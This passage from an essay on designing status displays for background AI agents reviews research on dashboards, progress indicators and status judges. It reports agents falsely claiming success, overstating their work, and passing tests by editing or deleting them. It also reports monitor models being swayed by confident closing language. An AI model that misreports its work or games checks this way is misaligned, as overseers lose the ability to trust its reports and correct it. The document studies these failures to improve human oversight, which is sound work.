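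The labels can also mislead people who don't know their exact definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, part of a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, defines five states for a long-running tool call: working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled. A call counts as completed even if the tool returned an error, because "failed" covers only errors in the exchange of messages between the programs. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, presents this as a clearer separation between the two kinds of error, which it is for programmers. But a display that showed green for "completed" would also show green for a database query that had failed.

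Similarly, the server only has to acknowledge a request to cancel, and the agent may still finish the work. A display that shows "cancelled" as soon as the user presses the button would present the user's request as if it were the agent's state.

### Finished is not the same as done

The difference between an agent that has stopped and one that has succeeded matters most, because users who have been working on something else are likely to look for the word "finished" first. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in coding agents' reports on their own work. In 235 of these claims (69.3%), the agent overstated what the work had achieved.

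In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a different copy of the project, so the pull request was not updated. Every event visible to the harness, including the tests and the push, was a success. In another case, an agent was asked to add a dropdown menu. It changed one form, built the program without errors and reported that everything was in place, but the page's other controls still used plain text boxes.

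*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of the software they worked on. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, 75.8% of the failures by agents that explicitly signal completion were "false successes", meaning the agent claimed to have finished the task but the database showed that it had not. When such an agent fails, the user will therefore usually read that it succeeded. The 75.8% is a share of failures, not of all completion messages.

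Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI now check for false claims of success when they assess their own models.

The wording of a status label can reduce the harm a little. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen on which a green icon means the task "finished successfully". OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional animated "pet" that floats over the user's other windows. According to *Codex app settings*, it shows whether Codex is running, waiting for input or ready for review. "Ready for review" is a better label than "finished successfully" because it shows that the agent has stopped and leaves the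 user to judge the result.

Evidence from outside the agent helps more. Claude Code can show a pull request's number beside the agent's status, and colours it green only if the project's automatic checks have passed and no review is blocking it. Anthropic advises users to look there for the result. The checks would not have caught the push to the wrong branch, but the agent cannot pass them just by writing a confident message.

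### The Signal Rail

A display limited to the information the harness has can still be much better than the ones in common use. Grella surveyed the moving indicators in four coding tools in August 2026. The terminal version of Codex has labels for five states, including WORKING, WAITING and THINKING, but shows the same spinner for all of them. Google's Gemini CLI also has one spinner, which freezes while the tool waits for the user to confirm something. Of the two monitoring programs, Codemux distinguishes four states and tmux-agent-indicator three, mostly by colour. Someone who isn't reading the words can tell little from the movement except whether the program is busy or needs attention.

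The survey did not cover Codex pets, which *OpenAI adds Codex Pets animated overlay to coding tool* (Gülen, 2026) reported in May, or the screen of agents that Anthropic released that month. The Anthropic screen fits the pattern, since its icon moves while the agent is working and uses colour to show the other states.

Grella's alternative, the Signal Rail, is a strip of small cells on one row of a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. A text label stands on its left, and there is room on the right for a value such as the elapsed time. The strip has three zones. The left 28% is for input from the user, the middle 44% for processing and the right 28% for output and action. Each of twelve states has its own rule of motion:

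| State | What the strip does |
|---|---|
| Idle | One marker stands still in the middle |
| Listening | A shape on the left grows and shrinks with the user's voice |
| Captured | That shape collapses into a compact block |
| Thinking | A bright head crosses the middle zone from left to right, again and again |
| Speaking | Short groups of cells set off from the output zone's edge and travel right |
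| Acting | The strip fills with real progress, or a small block moves if progress is unknown |
| Waiting | Everything freezes except one pulsing marker |
| Needs input | Two markers alternate, leading back towards the user's side |
| Complete | One sweep crosses to the right, and the strip stays evenly lit |
| Warning | A fixed pattern pulses twice without moving |
| Error | The strip lights up, goes black and settles into broken pieces |
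| Interrupted | Movement stops, draws back to the left and leaves a bright cut |

Movement to the right always means work is going forward, from what the user said to what the agent does. Movement to the left can appear only when the agent hands control back or abandons an operation. The head in the thinking state never bounces back and forth, as many scanning lights do, because the leftward movement would be only decorative.

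No two states differ only in colour, so users can still tell them apart on a monochrome screen. When two states apply at once, the display shows the one that ranks higher in a fixed order. For example, an error outranks a request for input, which outranks thinking or acting.

The software calculates twelve frames a second, each from the current state, the time spent in it and a few measured levels. The same inputs always give the same picture, so engineers can test the animation by comparing it with stored frames. Grella's versions in three programming languages matched exactly on 888 test frames.

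The rail's rules also forbid showing information the system doesn't have. A percentage appears only if a tool reports one; otherwise, a small block moves along the strip without filling it. Grella left the warning state out of the voice agent he built the rail for, because the agent had no real condition that could trigger a warning. His one exception to strict accuracy is that the strip stays at its highest value if a tool's reported progress slips back slightly. This prevents flicker but, he admits, can briefly overstate progress.

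Grella hypothesises that an interface that shows made-up progress will teach people to distrust everything else it shows. The design has not been tested with users. He proposes an experiment comparing the rail with a spinner, with and without the text label, to measure how quickly and accurately people identify each state. Until someone runs it, there is reason to be cautious, because people recognise few smart-speaker lights. The rail uses position and shape as well as timing, so it may be easier to read than a single light, but twelve patterns are a lot to learn. The rail gives no information to people who use screen readers.

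The way the rail handles unanswered questions shows that Grella designed it for conversation. If the voice agent asks a question and nobody answers, the strip goes back to idle after about 15 seconds. A user who looks up from other work a minute later would think the agent had nothing to do, although it is waiting for them. A display for background work should keep the request on screen until the user responds. The rail already treats errors this way, and the broken pattern stays on screen even after the program exits.

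The ban on invention doesn't supply facts the harness lacks. If an agent kept running the same failing command with small variations, the rail would alternate between thinking and acting, exactly as it would for an agent that was nearly done. Something has to look at the results to tell the two apart.

### How Sidekick judges progress

Sidekick adds a status judge, a second model that assesses whether the agent's last action did what it should. Chang and colleagues built it for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard as a person would. While the agent works in the background, a small window stays on top of the user's other windows. It shows a one-sentence summary of the agent's latest message, a thumbnail of its screen and a colour. The software sets the colour in these steps:

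1. Sidekick takes a screenshot before and after each of the agent's actions.
2. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compares the two. It assesses whether the new screen matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal.
3. If it does not match, Sidekick records an error. Most errors are actions that changed nothing or led to the wrong result.
4. Sidekick counts errors in a row.
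5. The window is green at first. It turns yellow when the count goes above 3, orange above 6 and red above 8. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent until the user steps in.

Suppose an agent has to copy numbers from a table but has closed the window containing it. The agent clicks where the table used to be, and nothing happens. The agent's window turns yellow after the fourth failed action and orange after the seventh, and the agent stops after the ninth. The color changes give the user two chances to notice the problem before the agent stops, and stopping limits the damage if the user misses both.

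Counting only consecutive errors lets the agent recover from small slips without disturbing the user, and filters out many of the judge's isolated mistakes. But the rule is much better at detecting an agent that is stuck than one that makes mistakes and keeps going. If each success restarts the count, an agent that fails three times, succeeds once and fails three times again would never turn the window yellow, although most of its actions fail. Neither would an agent that types one wrong number and moves on.

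Chang and colleagues based the thresholds on the errors they saw while developing the prototype with one agent and simple tasks. An agent that normally needs several attempts to find a button would need higher thresholds. On a task where a single wrong click can send an email or delete a file, the display first turns yellow too late to prevent the mistake.

### The Sidekick experiment

Thirty people, with an average age of 22.6, played the role of a teaching assistant doing two tasks at the same time. The primary task was two-digit addition and subtraction in a browser. The secondary task was to copy students' scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. An agent could do the copying in a window behind the browser, but the researchers had instructed it to make two random errors in every column.

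Each correct sum earned one point and each wrong sum lost one. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so finding and fixing an error was worth 15 points. If the agent filled all 48 cells and nobody corrected anything, the spreadsheet scored 54 of a possible 144 points. Chang and colleagues had tuned the penalty in pilot studies, because people ignored the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller and stopped using the agent when it was larger.

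Each person worked for eight sessions of eight minutes. They did both jobs by hand in the first and last, and in between used each of three displays twice, in varying order:

- *Chat*: the agent's messages in an ordinary chat window behind the browser.
- *Peripheral text*: the same chat, plus a small window beside the sums with a short summary of what the agent was doing. Its colour never changed.
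- *Sidekick*: the same chat, plus the window with changing colours and a thumbnail, and all of Sidekick's other features.

| Measure (average per session) | By hand | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
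| Time spent on the agent per switch | – | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

People scored significantly higher with chat or Sidekick than by hand, but the gain with peripheral text was not significant. With Sidekick, they got higher spreadsheet scores and left fewer errors than with either of the other displays. Sidekick did not significantly change how often people switched to the agent or how long they stayed, so they apparently caught more errors without watching it more. They rated Sidekick as more helpful than the other displays and better for stepping in on time, although they found all three about equally demanding.

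Sidekick users' spreadsheet score was 19.5 points higher than chat users', nearly all of it because they left fewer errors. They left 1.2 fewer, and each error lowered the score by 15 points, which accounts for 18 points of the difference.

In total score, Sidekick's lead over chat shrank to about 14 points and was only marginally significant (p = 0.079), because its users scored lower on arithmetic, the primary task. Subtracting the spreadsheet score from the total leaves about 64 points for arithmetic with Sidekick and 69 or 70 with each of the other displays. Chang and colleagues found no significant difference in arithmetic scores among the displays and concluded that Sidekick did not disrupt the sums. The gap could be chance. If it is real, the lower arithmetic scores offset about a quarter of what Sidekick's users gained on the spreadsheet. One participant complained that too many things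 were going on and would have preferred a simple colour cue on request.

### Why the text window did no better than chat

A peripheral text summary kept information about the agent in plain view, as continuous displays are meant to, but was no better than a chat window hidden behind the browser. Participants gave several reasons, including that they could not read the summary while doing a sum and that, when they did look at it, they had to work out from the wording whether something was wrong.

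The unchanging colour may also have done harm. One participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". A quiet alarm panel is similarly ambiguous, but people know it reports only faults. A window that keeps updating its text gives the impression that something is checking the agent's work, but nothing was. The summaries were shortened versions of the agent's own messages, so if the agent had entered a wrong score and believed the column complete, the window would have shown it as complete.

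The scores fit this explanation. Calculating back from the points gives about 35 filled cells at the end of a session with peripheral text, compared with about 39 with chat or Sidekick. People with peripheral text left about as many errors as people with chat. Their agents seem to have spent more time stalled or finished while the users carried on with their sums. Chat users may have checked on their agents sooner because chat gives no reassurance. The four-cell difference could also be due to chance, and the experiment did not measure how long the agents were idle.

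Anthropic's agent screen, as the company describes it, also depends on what the agent writes. The row for a working agent displays what the agent "says it's doing", and a small model rewrites this summary from time to time. The summary helps the user remember which job is which, but it is weak evidence that the job is going well. A designer can make that clear by visibly separating the agent's own account from anything that somebody has checked.

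### What the colour contributed

Sidekick cut errors nearly in half compared with peripheral text, but the experiment cannot show how much of this was due to the window's green, yellow and red colors, because the two differed in many other ways. Sidekick's window also had the thumbnail. When users returned to the agent, they could hear a spoken summary while Sidekick replayed the screenshots, and see which cells the agent had filled most recently. While they watched, Sidekick read the agent's reasoning aloud and marked each click on the screen. It also paused the agent at red. Any of these features might have helped people find a wrong score.

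It is unclear whether the colour reacted to the planted errors. Two wrong entries scattered through a column would not count as four failed actions in a row unless the judge counted the clicks and keystrokes behind each entry separately. Because the agent was following an instruction to make the errors, a judge that compared the screen with the agent's current subgoal could also have judged them successful. Chang and colleagues do not report how often the window changed colour or what triggered the changes. In interviews, 21 of the 30 participants said the colours showed the agent's state and helped them step in, but they may have been thinking of times when the agent got stuck. The replay is at least as plausible an explanation for how they caught the wrong entries.

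A fairer test of the colour would add it to the peripheral text window and change nothing else. The participant who found Sidekick too busy had asked for something similar.

The colour is only as reliable as the judge behind it, and Chang and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy. *OpenComputer* (2026) offers a rough guide from the related problem of deciding whether an agent has completed a task on a desktop computer. A language model that reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screen agreed with human assessors on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that directly inspected the application's state agreed on 113. The model missed mistakes that were important but tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones. Sidekick's judge has an easier task because it checks one action at a time, but it also works from screenshots, so it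 could miss similarly small mistakes in a spreadsheet.

Where a designer can write a direct check, it is therefore likely to work better than a model's judgement. In Sidekick's experiment, a few lines of code could have compared every cell with the reference table. But a user who could supply such a check for every task would need the display less. Many tasks people delegate to agents have no reference table, and for those tasks a model's judgement is the only kind available while the agent is running.

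*EchoPath* (2026) describes a similar judge that also compares screenshots from before and after each action, but sorts the outcome into finer categories of succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. "Pending" covers operations that still seem to be in progress, such as a slow page load, which a plain match-or-error test could count as a failure. The judge is instructed not to infer success from indirect signs, such as an icon showing that a program is open. When text must be exact, it has to check for extra or missing characters even if the requested words are visible.

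The judge's other inputs also matter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that models acting as judges treat confident closing language as evidence that a task is complete, and a long series of actions as evidence of success. Agents that falsely claim success produce both. A judge that sees only the request and the screen avoids being misled by confident closing language, but it doesn't know what the agent was trying to do.

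Sidekick's colours also break Vicente and Rasmussen's rule that each cue should have one meaning. In the peripheral window, green means that the work is going smoothly. When the user returns to the agent, green marks its earlier actions and blue marks its recent ones. A user who has just learned the first meaning of green could think that a green cell marks a correct action.

### Returning to the task

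Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calm Agent* that a background task can run for hours while its user attends to it for a few seconds at a time. Drawing on calm technology, they want the display to be unobtrusive between those checks and to make each check short and useful.

They describe three things a user might come back to do. *Delegate* means giving the agent a goal, or changing it, in words. *Adjust* means using a ready-made control, such as a pause button. *Check* means looking at the state of the task without asking for anything. All three draw on one stored record of the task:

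T = ⟨G, C, S, A, H⟩

The record contains the goal (G), the constraints (C), the state that the system can observe (S), the actions currently available (A) and the history (H). Because the record is separate from the conversation, the user can check the current status without scrolling through old messages. The record also lets the controls stay in place when the goal changes. If someone asks for jazz instead of quiet background music, the system updates the goal and leaves the pause button where it was.

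Jin and colleagues built a desktop prototype called Orvlet. Each running task appears as a small pill at the edge of the screen, with a label, a status and one main control. If nothing needs attention, the pill fades to half transparency after three seconds. Pointing at it restores it and opens a card with more detail. When the agent lacks information it needs, its question appears at the edge of the screen until the user reads or dismisses it, while the cursor stays in the document the user is writing.

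The fading pill follows the same reasoning as the dark flight deck and has the same weakness. It returns to full strength when the agent asks for something, so it stays faded if the agent makes a mistake without noticing. Orvlet's examples, which include playing music, counting down a break and comparing two share prices, mostly avoid this problem because the software can read most of the state directly. Jin and colleagues report no tests with users, and a longer task with more room for hidden errors would be a harder test than any of these examples. A status judge could partly compensate by bringing the pill back when the work seems to have stalled.

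The Sidekick experiment gives some support to their emphasis on the user's return, because participants praised the replay as well as the colours. Sidekick pauses the agent while the summary plays, so the situation does not change while the user catches up. Claude Code posts a short recap when the user reopens a session.

Such a recap should show the user something they can compare with what they asked for. In the "Done" case, a recap in the agent's own words would have accurately listed 225 passed tests and a successful push. If the recap had shown the branch that the pull request tracked next to the branch the agent had pushed to, the user would have spotted the mistake in a few seconds.

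## Showing the state of many AI agents at once

A short recap may be enough for someone returning to one agent, but someone running five also has to know which one to return to first. Each agent also gets less of the screen.

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, distinguishes interaction time, the time an operator spends getting a robot working well, from neglect time, the time the robot can then run before its performance drops too far. If each robot needs one minute of the operator's time and then runs well for four, the operator can keep at most five going, with no time for anything else. With three robots, the operator has two minutes in every five for a primary task.

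AI agents stop at less regular intervals. One may work for an hour while another stops after twenty seconds to ask a question. Checking them on a schedule wastes time, so the display has to show which one has stopped.

### How developers watch several agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who often run several coding agents in separate sessions. Eight of them usually had three sessions open at once. They mostly started extra sessions to fill the time while they waited for one agent to finish.

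Ten developers arranged their screens so they could see every agent session at a glance. Five split the main screen between two to four sessions, which made the windows so small that they easily missed details. Two stacked their terminals and watched the spinner in each tab, and three kept one session large with the others in a side panel. The other four developers gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. With all these arrangements, developers often missed updates when they turned away, even briefly.

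The developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but the developers missed these most often. They could see every window at a glance, but a question appeared as just one line of text in a long log.

The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could usually review the results afterwards instead of monitoring the agents live. Relying on later review becomes harder as tasks get longer, because an agent can spend hours on a mistake before anyone looks.

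### The ParallelPilot dashboard

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to work alongside developers' existing coding tools. A planner proposes how to divide the work among agents, a logger records each session, and a dashboard shows them all together. In the experiment, some developers kept the dashboard on a second monitor and worked with the agents on their other screens.

Each task has a card in one of three columns, labelled Done, Running Now and Next. The dashboard updates about every two and a half seconds, and a card's colour shows the state of its task:

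- *Blue* means the agent is running. The card lists the files it has touched and gives a one-line summary of its activity.
- *Yellow and blinking* means the agent has asked a question, hit an error or been inactive for a long time. A line of text explains which.
- *Green* means the agent has reported that it is finished. The card asks the developer to check the result, and moves to Done only after the developer confirms it.

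The last rule keeps an agent's claim to have finished separate from a person's acceptance of the work.

Yellow has three meanings, but each calls for the user to check the agent's terminal, which a button on the card opens. The colour can be wrong because it depends on a language model to detect from the logs whether the agent needs help. If the model misses a question, the card may stay blue while the agent waits.

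### Which agent comes first

The planner also puts a star on tasks that are worth checking early. In Long and colleagues' example, two tasks change the same file, so one agent has to do them in turn. The earlier task gets a star because the later one cannot start until the developer has accepted it. But the planner assigns stars before the work begins, so if two cards start blinking together, the developer still has to read both explanations and choose which task to check first.

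Software could make that choice instead. Lewis and colleagues tested this with simulated rescue robots, whose operators searched camera pictures for victims and took over any robot that got into trouble. In one experiment, 30 people controlled six robots with no alarms, with a panel showing every robot in trouble, or with one alarm at a time in order of arrival. The order should not have mattered, because all the faults were equally hard to fix, but operators spent a total of 933 seconds getting to faulty robots with the full panel, 1,120 with single alarms and 1,210 with no alarms. They were significantly faster with the full panel than with no alarms. They also got to victims sooner with the full panel than in the other two conditions.

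Another experiment used eight robots and faults that took different times to fix. Operators saw one alarm at a time, either in order of arrival or with the quickest repair first. Quickest-first is the best rule for getting through a queue. If one job takes a minute and another takes ten, doing the short one first makes the second job wait one minute instead of ten. But operators did worse with this rule than Lewis and colleagues had predicted. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people may switch tasks more easily when they choose the switch themselves.

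However, operators missed an average of 15 victims with the full panel, compared with 13 when the quickest repair came first and 11 with alarms in order of arrival. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, were more positive about the same comparison, concluding that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. They found quickest-first statistically indistinguishable from the best condition on every measure except missed victims. A sensible compromise for AI agents would be to show everything that is waiting and suggest an order, but neither experiment tested that.

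The quickest job may be the least important. An agent waiting for a one-word answer usually does no harm, while one that is changing the wrong files does more damage every minute. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a ranking method from aerospace and medical devices, which multiplies a failure's severity by its probability and by exposure to it. Multiplying these factors can rank a rare disaster below a common nuisance. The paper reduces this problem by using severity to decide which failures a person must review. Any such ranking leaves out failures that no monitor has flagged.

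Grouping the agents is another way to save space. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office, and users can put agents that share a task into a team. Each desk opens into several levels of detail. Eight people answered questions about agents' finished runs in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 on an existing dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. But the participants looked at one recorded run at a time, so the result supports the way the desks present detail but doesn't show whether the office helps users find the agent that needs their attention.

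AgentGUI can also spare users some interruptions. A manager model checks idle agents' work against the task and sends the agents back to work if something is missing. In a test with small models, a single audit raised one model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only whether the 15 required items were present, so the test did not measure the quality of the work.

### The ParallelPilot experiment

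Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small app projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant. They had 20 minutes per project to work on six tickets (written requests for changes). Two tickets required changes to the same file, two others depended on each other, and one called for a product or policy decision. The developers didn't have to review or merge the code.

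The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Measure (average) | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
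| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
| Switching context instead of making progress | 3.81 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success at redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot. The true gain could be larger, because 14 of the 16 finished all six tickets with it and had nothing left to do.

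It is hard to say how much of this was due to the dashboard. ParallelPilot also planned the work and gave each agent its own copy of the project's files, so agents were less likely to interfere with each other. Developers whose ratings of coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute. Improvements in the monitoring ratings correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with output. These correlations are exploratory and come from 16 people, but they suggest that the planner did more for output while the dashboard did more to make the work feel manageable.

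The number of agents may have risen because ParallelPilot's default plan led some developers to run an extra one. The plan uses three agents, and developers averaged 3.25 at peak.

The figures for awareness and context switching are also the developers' own ratings. Long and colleagues did not measure how many questions or errors each person missed.

### Why awareness rose without control

Developers felt much better informed with ParallelPilot, but not clearly better able to correct an agent. Both ratings of control rose slightly, and a study of 16 people could have missed a modest improvement, but the ratings of awareness rose much more.

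One likely reason is that ParallelPilot changed how developers learned of a problem but hardly changed how they could fix it. With or without the dashboard, they had to read the agent's work and type instructions to the same coding assistant. A blinking card showed them which terminal had the problem, but they still had to work out what had gone wrong.

The dashboard also helped little when an agent was busy doing the wrong thing, because the agent's card would be blue, like the card of an agent doing well. One developer said the plan gave them "a tendency to just keep going forward" and made follow-up questions less likely.

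Some developers lost knowledge that they used to gain from tracking the agents themselves. Two said that each time they switched sessions in their usual setup, they had to reconstruct what the agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". This fits the ratings in the table, where awareness of overall progress rose by 2.63 points, while awareness of each agent's work, which matters more for correcting an agent, rose by only 1.06.

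Other experiments confirm that people can be active and well informed without catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people three web tasks to run at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only half of the people affected noticed. A status display would have shown all six agents working normally and then finishing.

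Long and colleagues conclude that an overview needs to let people quickly reach the code, decisions and evidence behind each status. They would also vary the amount of detail with the task, since a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a corrected typo.

### A progress bar that rests on evidence

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fits about three dozen projects on a laptop screen, each on one row with a name, a percentage and a bar. Colours mark projects that are blocked, waiting for a decision or short of evidence. A counter shows how many projects are in each group, and clicking it hides the rest. On one day in November 2026, ten of the 36 projects in one workspace were blocked or waiting for a decision, so showing only those would have cut the list by almost three quarters.

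The bar depends on a checklist for each project, in which every item has a weight. One agent drafts the checklist, and other agents do the work. When a working agent finishes something, it files a receipt that states the result, names the supporting files and gives the next step. The Desk accepts the receipt only if:

1. the items it reports on are in the current checklist;
2. the supporting files are inside the project;
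3. each file matches its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change.

The program then calculates progress by multiplying each item's weight by the share completed and adding up the results. The dark part of the bar shows progress backed by receipts. A lighter part shows an agent's earlier estimate for work that no receipt has measured yet, and the program keeps the date of that estimate.

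In Ye and colleagues' example, an item worth 30% of a project calls for 30 baseline runs, which are experiments that provide a standard for comparison. An agent that had completed 17 runs reports that it has now completed 23:

before: 30 × 17/30 = 17 points

after: 30 × 23/30 = 23 points

The six extra runs lengthen the dark part of the bar from 47 to 53 points. The lighter part stays at 11.4, so the total rises from 58.4% to 64.4%. A user who doubts the new figure can open the files it is based on.

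This is much better than asking an agent for a percentage, but the checks do not show that the work is right. A matching hash shows that the file is the one named in the receipt and that nobody has changed it since. If the agent had used the wrong data in all six runs, or written a false log, the hash would still match and the project would still gain six points, just as false entries can still balance in double-entry bookkeeping.

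The percentage also depends on weights that an agent proposed. If the baseline runs were worth 10% of the project, the same six runs would add only two points. The bar doesn't measure the time remaining, since the last items may be the hardest. If the checklist leaves out a requirement, every item can pass before the project is finished. To guard against this, the Desk doesn't show 100% until the project has also been accepted, and users can inspect the checklist.

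A good checklist can keep easy successes from making a project look more finished than it is. One of Ye and colleagues' hardware projects had passed all 30 of its component checks, but its progress bar stood at 25% because the components did not yet work together and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests. A display that counted passed tests would have made the project look nearly complete.

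The evidence for the Desk so far comes from its developers' daily use. About 30 members of their lab use it, and the developers plan a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table.

Marking requirements as met may make people more confident in an agent's wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people check an agent's answers, with and without a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Green ticks marked the requirements that the agent had apparently met. People judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the list and 72.9% without it, which is not a meaningful difference. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the list and 3.64 without it. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to this false confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly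 reported as met also got a tick.

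## Showing goals and plans that an AI agent does not explicitly store

Receipts and green ticks show what an agent has already done. To catch a mistake early, a user also needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve and what it will do next. This is easy to show for an autopilot, because its target altitude is a number in memory and the software that steers the aircraft uses the same number. If the pilot changes the target from 10,000 feet to 8,000, the display and the aircraft's behaviour change together.

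An agent built on a language model has no single variable that stores its goal. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The request is in the conversation. The agent may write a plan, and it may write some reasoning before each action. As the model processes this text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations, which determine the next word. Something in the text or the activations may count as a goal, but a designer can't assume that the written plan determines what the agent does.

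### The case against an ecological display

These facts support an argument that ecological interface design cannot work for AI agents:

1. An ecological display shows a system's state against the constraints on it, so the designer has to know the constraints and be able to read the state.
2. The part of the state that users most need to see is the agent's goal and plan.
3. The goal and plan are spread through text and activations, and nobody can read them reliably.
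4. The designer therefore has nothing reliable to connect the display to.

Control engineers define exactly what it means for a state to be readable. They call a system *observable* if its state can be worked out from its outputs over time, given known rules for how the state changes. Sarter uses the word more broadly, to include what a person notices and understands.

Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, applied the idea to displays. They describe the system with two equations:

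dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the state, u is what the automation does to it, and y is what the user sees. The matrices A and B describe how the state changes, and each row of C picks out one quantity to display.

Vinod and colleagues define a *user information index*, which counts how many independent dimensions of a system's state a user can work out from the display. Their example is a robot that moves along a line and has a camera that turns independently. The state consists of the robot's position, velocity and acceleration and the camera's heading, and the user has to keep the velocity above a minimum. Someone who sees the position can work out the velocity from how fast the position changes, and the acceleration from how fast the velocity changes, so a display of position alone scores 3.

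| What the display shows | User information index | Can the user work out the velocity? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | Yes |
| Velocity | 2 | Yes |
| Acceleration | 1 | No |
| Acceleration and heading | 2 | No |
| Position and heading | 4 | Yes |

Acceleration is not enough because the user would also have to know the starting speed. Acceleration and heading together score as high as velocity alone, but they leave out velocity, which the task requires. Vinod and colleagues therefore check whether adding the task's variable to a display would raise its index. Adding velocity to acceleration and heading raises the index from 2 to 3, so that display is inadequate. Adding velocity to position leaves the index at 3, so position is sufficient.

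They also set a minimum index that rises as the user's trust in the automation falls, and then look for the display that meets both conditions with the fewest quantities. Position or velocity alone is enough for a trusting user, but the least trusting user needs position and heading, from which they can work out the whole state.

The method assumes that the designer knows the equations, that the automation works correctly and that the user can make the necessary inferences. The last two assumptions would not have held on TK1951. A more basic obstacle with a language model is that nobody can write down the row that picks "goal" out of its state, as a row picks velocity out of the robot's state. Whoever runs the model can record all of its text and activations, so in one sense the whole state is available, but without that row nobody can check whether a display contains enough to recover the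 goal.

The argument is therefore right about the agent, at least for now. But it depends on the assumption that the display has to show the agent, and Vicente and Rasmussen's original display of DURESS showed no controller.

### Showing the work instead of the agent

A coding agent acts on files, tests, accounts and money, and ordinary software can measure all of these. Suppose the developer's project has 240 tests, of which 239 pass and one, which checks the total on an invoice, fails. An abstraction hierarchy for the repair might look like this:

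| Level | What it describes | Live signal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The total is correct and the rest of the program still works | Results of the invoice test and the other 239 |
| Abstract function | What has to balance or stay within limits | Tests passing, failing and missing; spending against the budget; actions that nobody can undo |
| Generalised function | Finding the fault, editing, testing, publishing | Number of edits since the last test run |
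| Physical function | Files, tools and accounts | Changed files; permissions granted and used |
| Physical form | Where the work is | Folder, copy of the project and branch |

None of these signals depends on what the agent writes about itself. The harness tracks spending and permissions and can run the tests, and the version control system lists the changed files.

The links between levels make the display more useful than a list. Suppose the invoice test expects a total of 110 and the program returns 100. The agent could correct the program or change the test to expect 100, and a light for the test would turn green either way. If the display connects that result to the files the agent changed, the developer can see that the test passes because the agent edited the test.

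Subtracting the number of tests that now pass or fail from the number at the start would catch another shortcut, deleting tests. If the project started with 240 tests, and 237 now pass and none fail, three are missing. This check works even if nobody thought to forbid the agent to delete tests. It requires a starting count that the agent cannot change, so the harness should take that count from the original copy of the project.

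Irreversible actions need to be shown before they run, because showing that an agent has deleted a database doesn't help once the data is gone. The harness can intercept a tool call, hold it and display it as a request. However, it can only hold actions that it recognises, and a script with a harmless name may contain the deletion.

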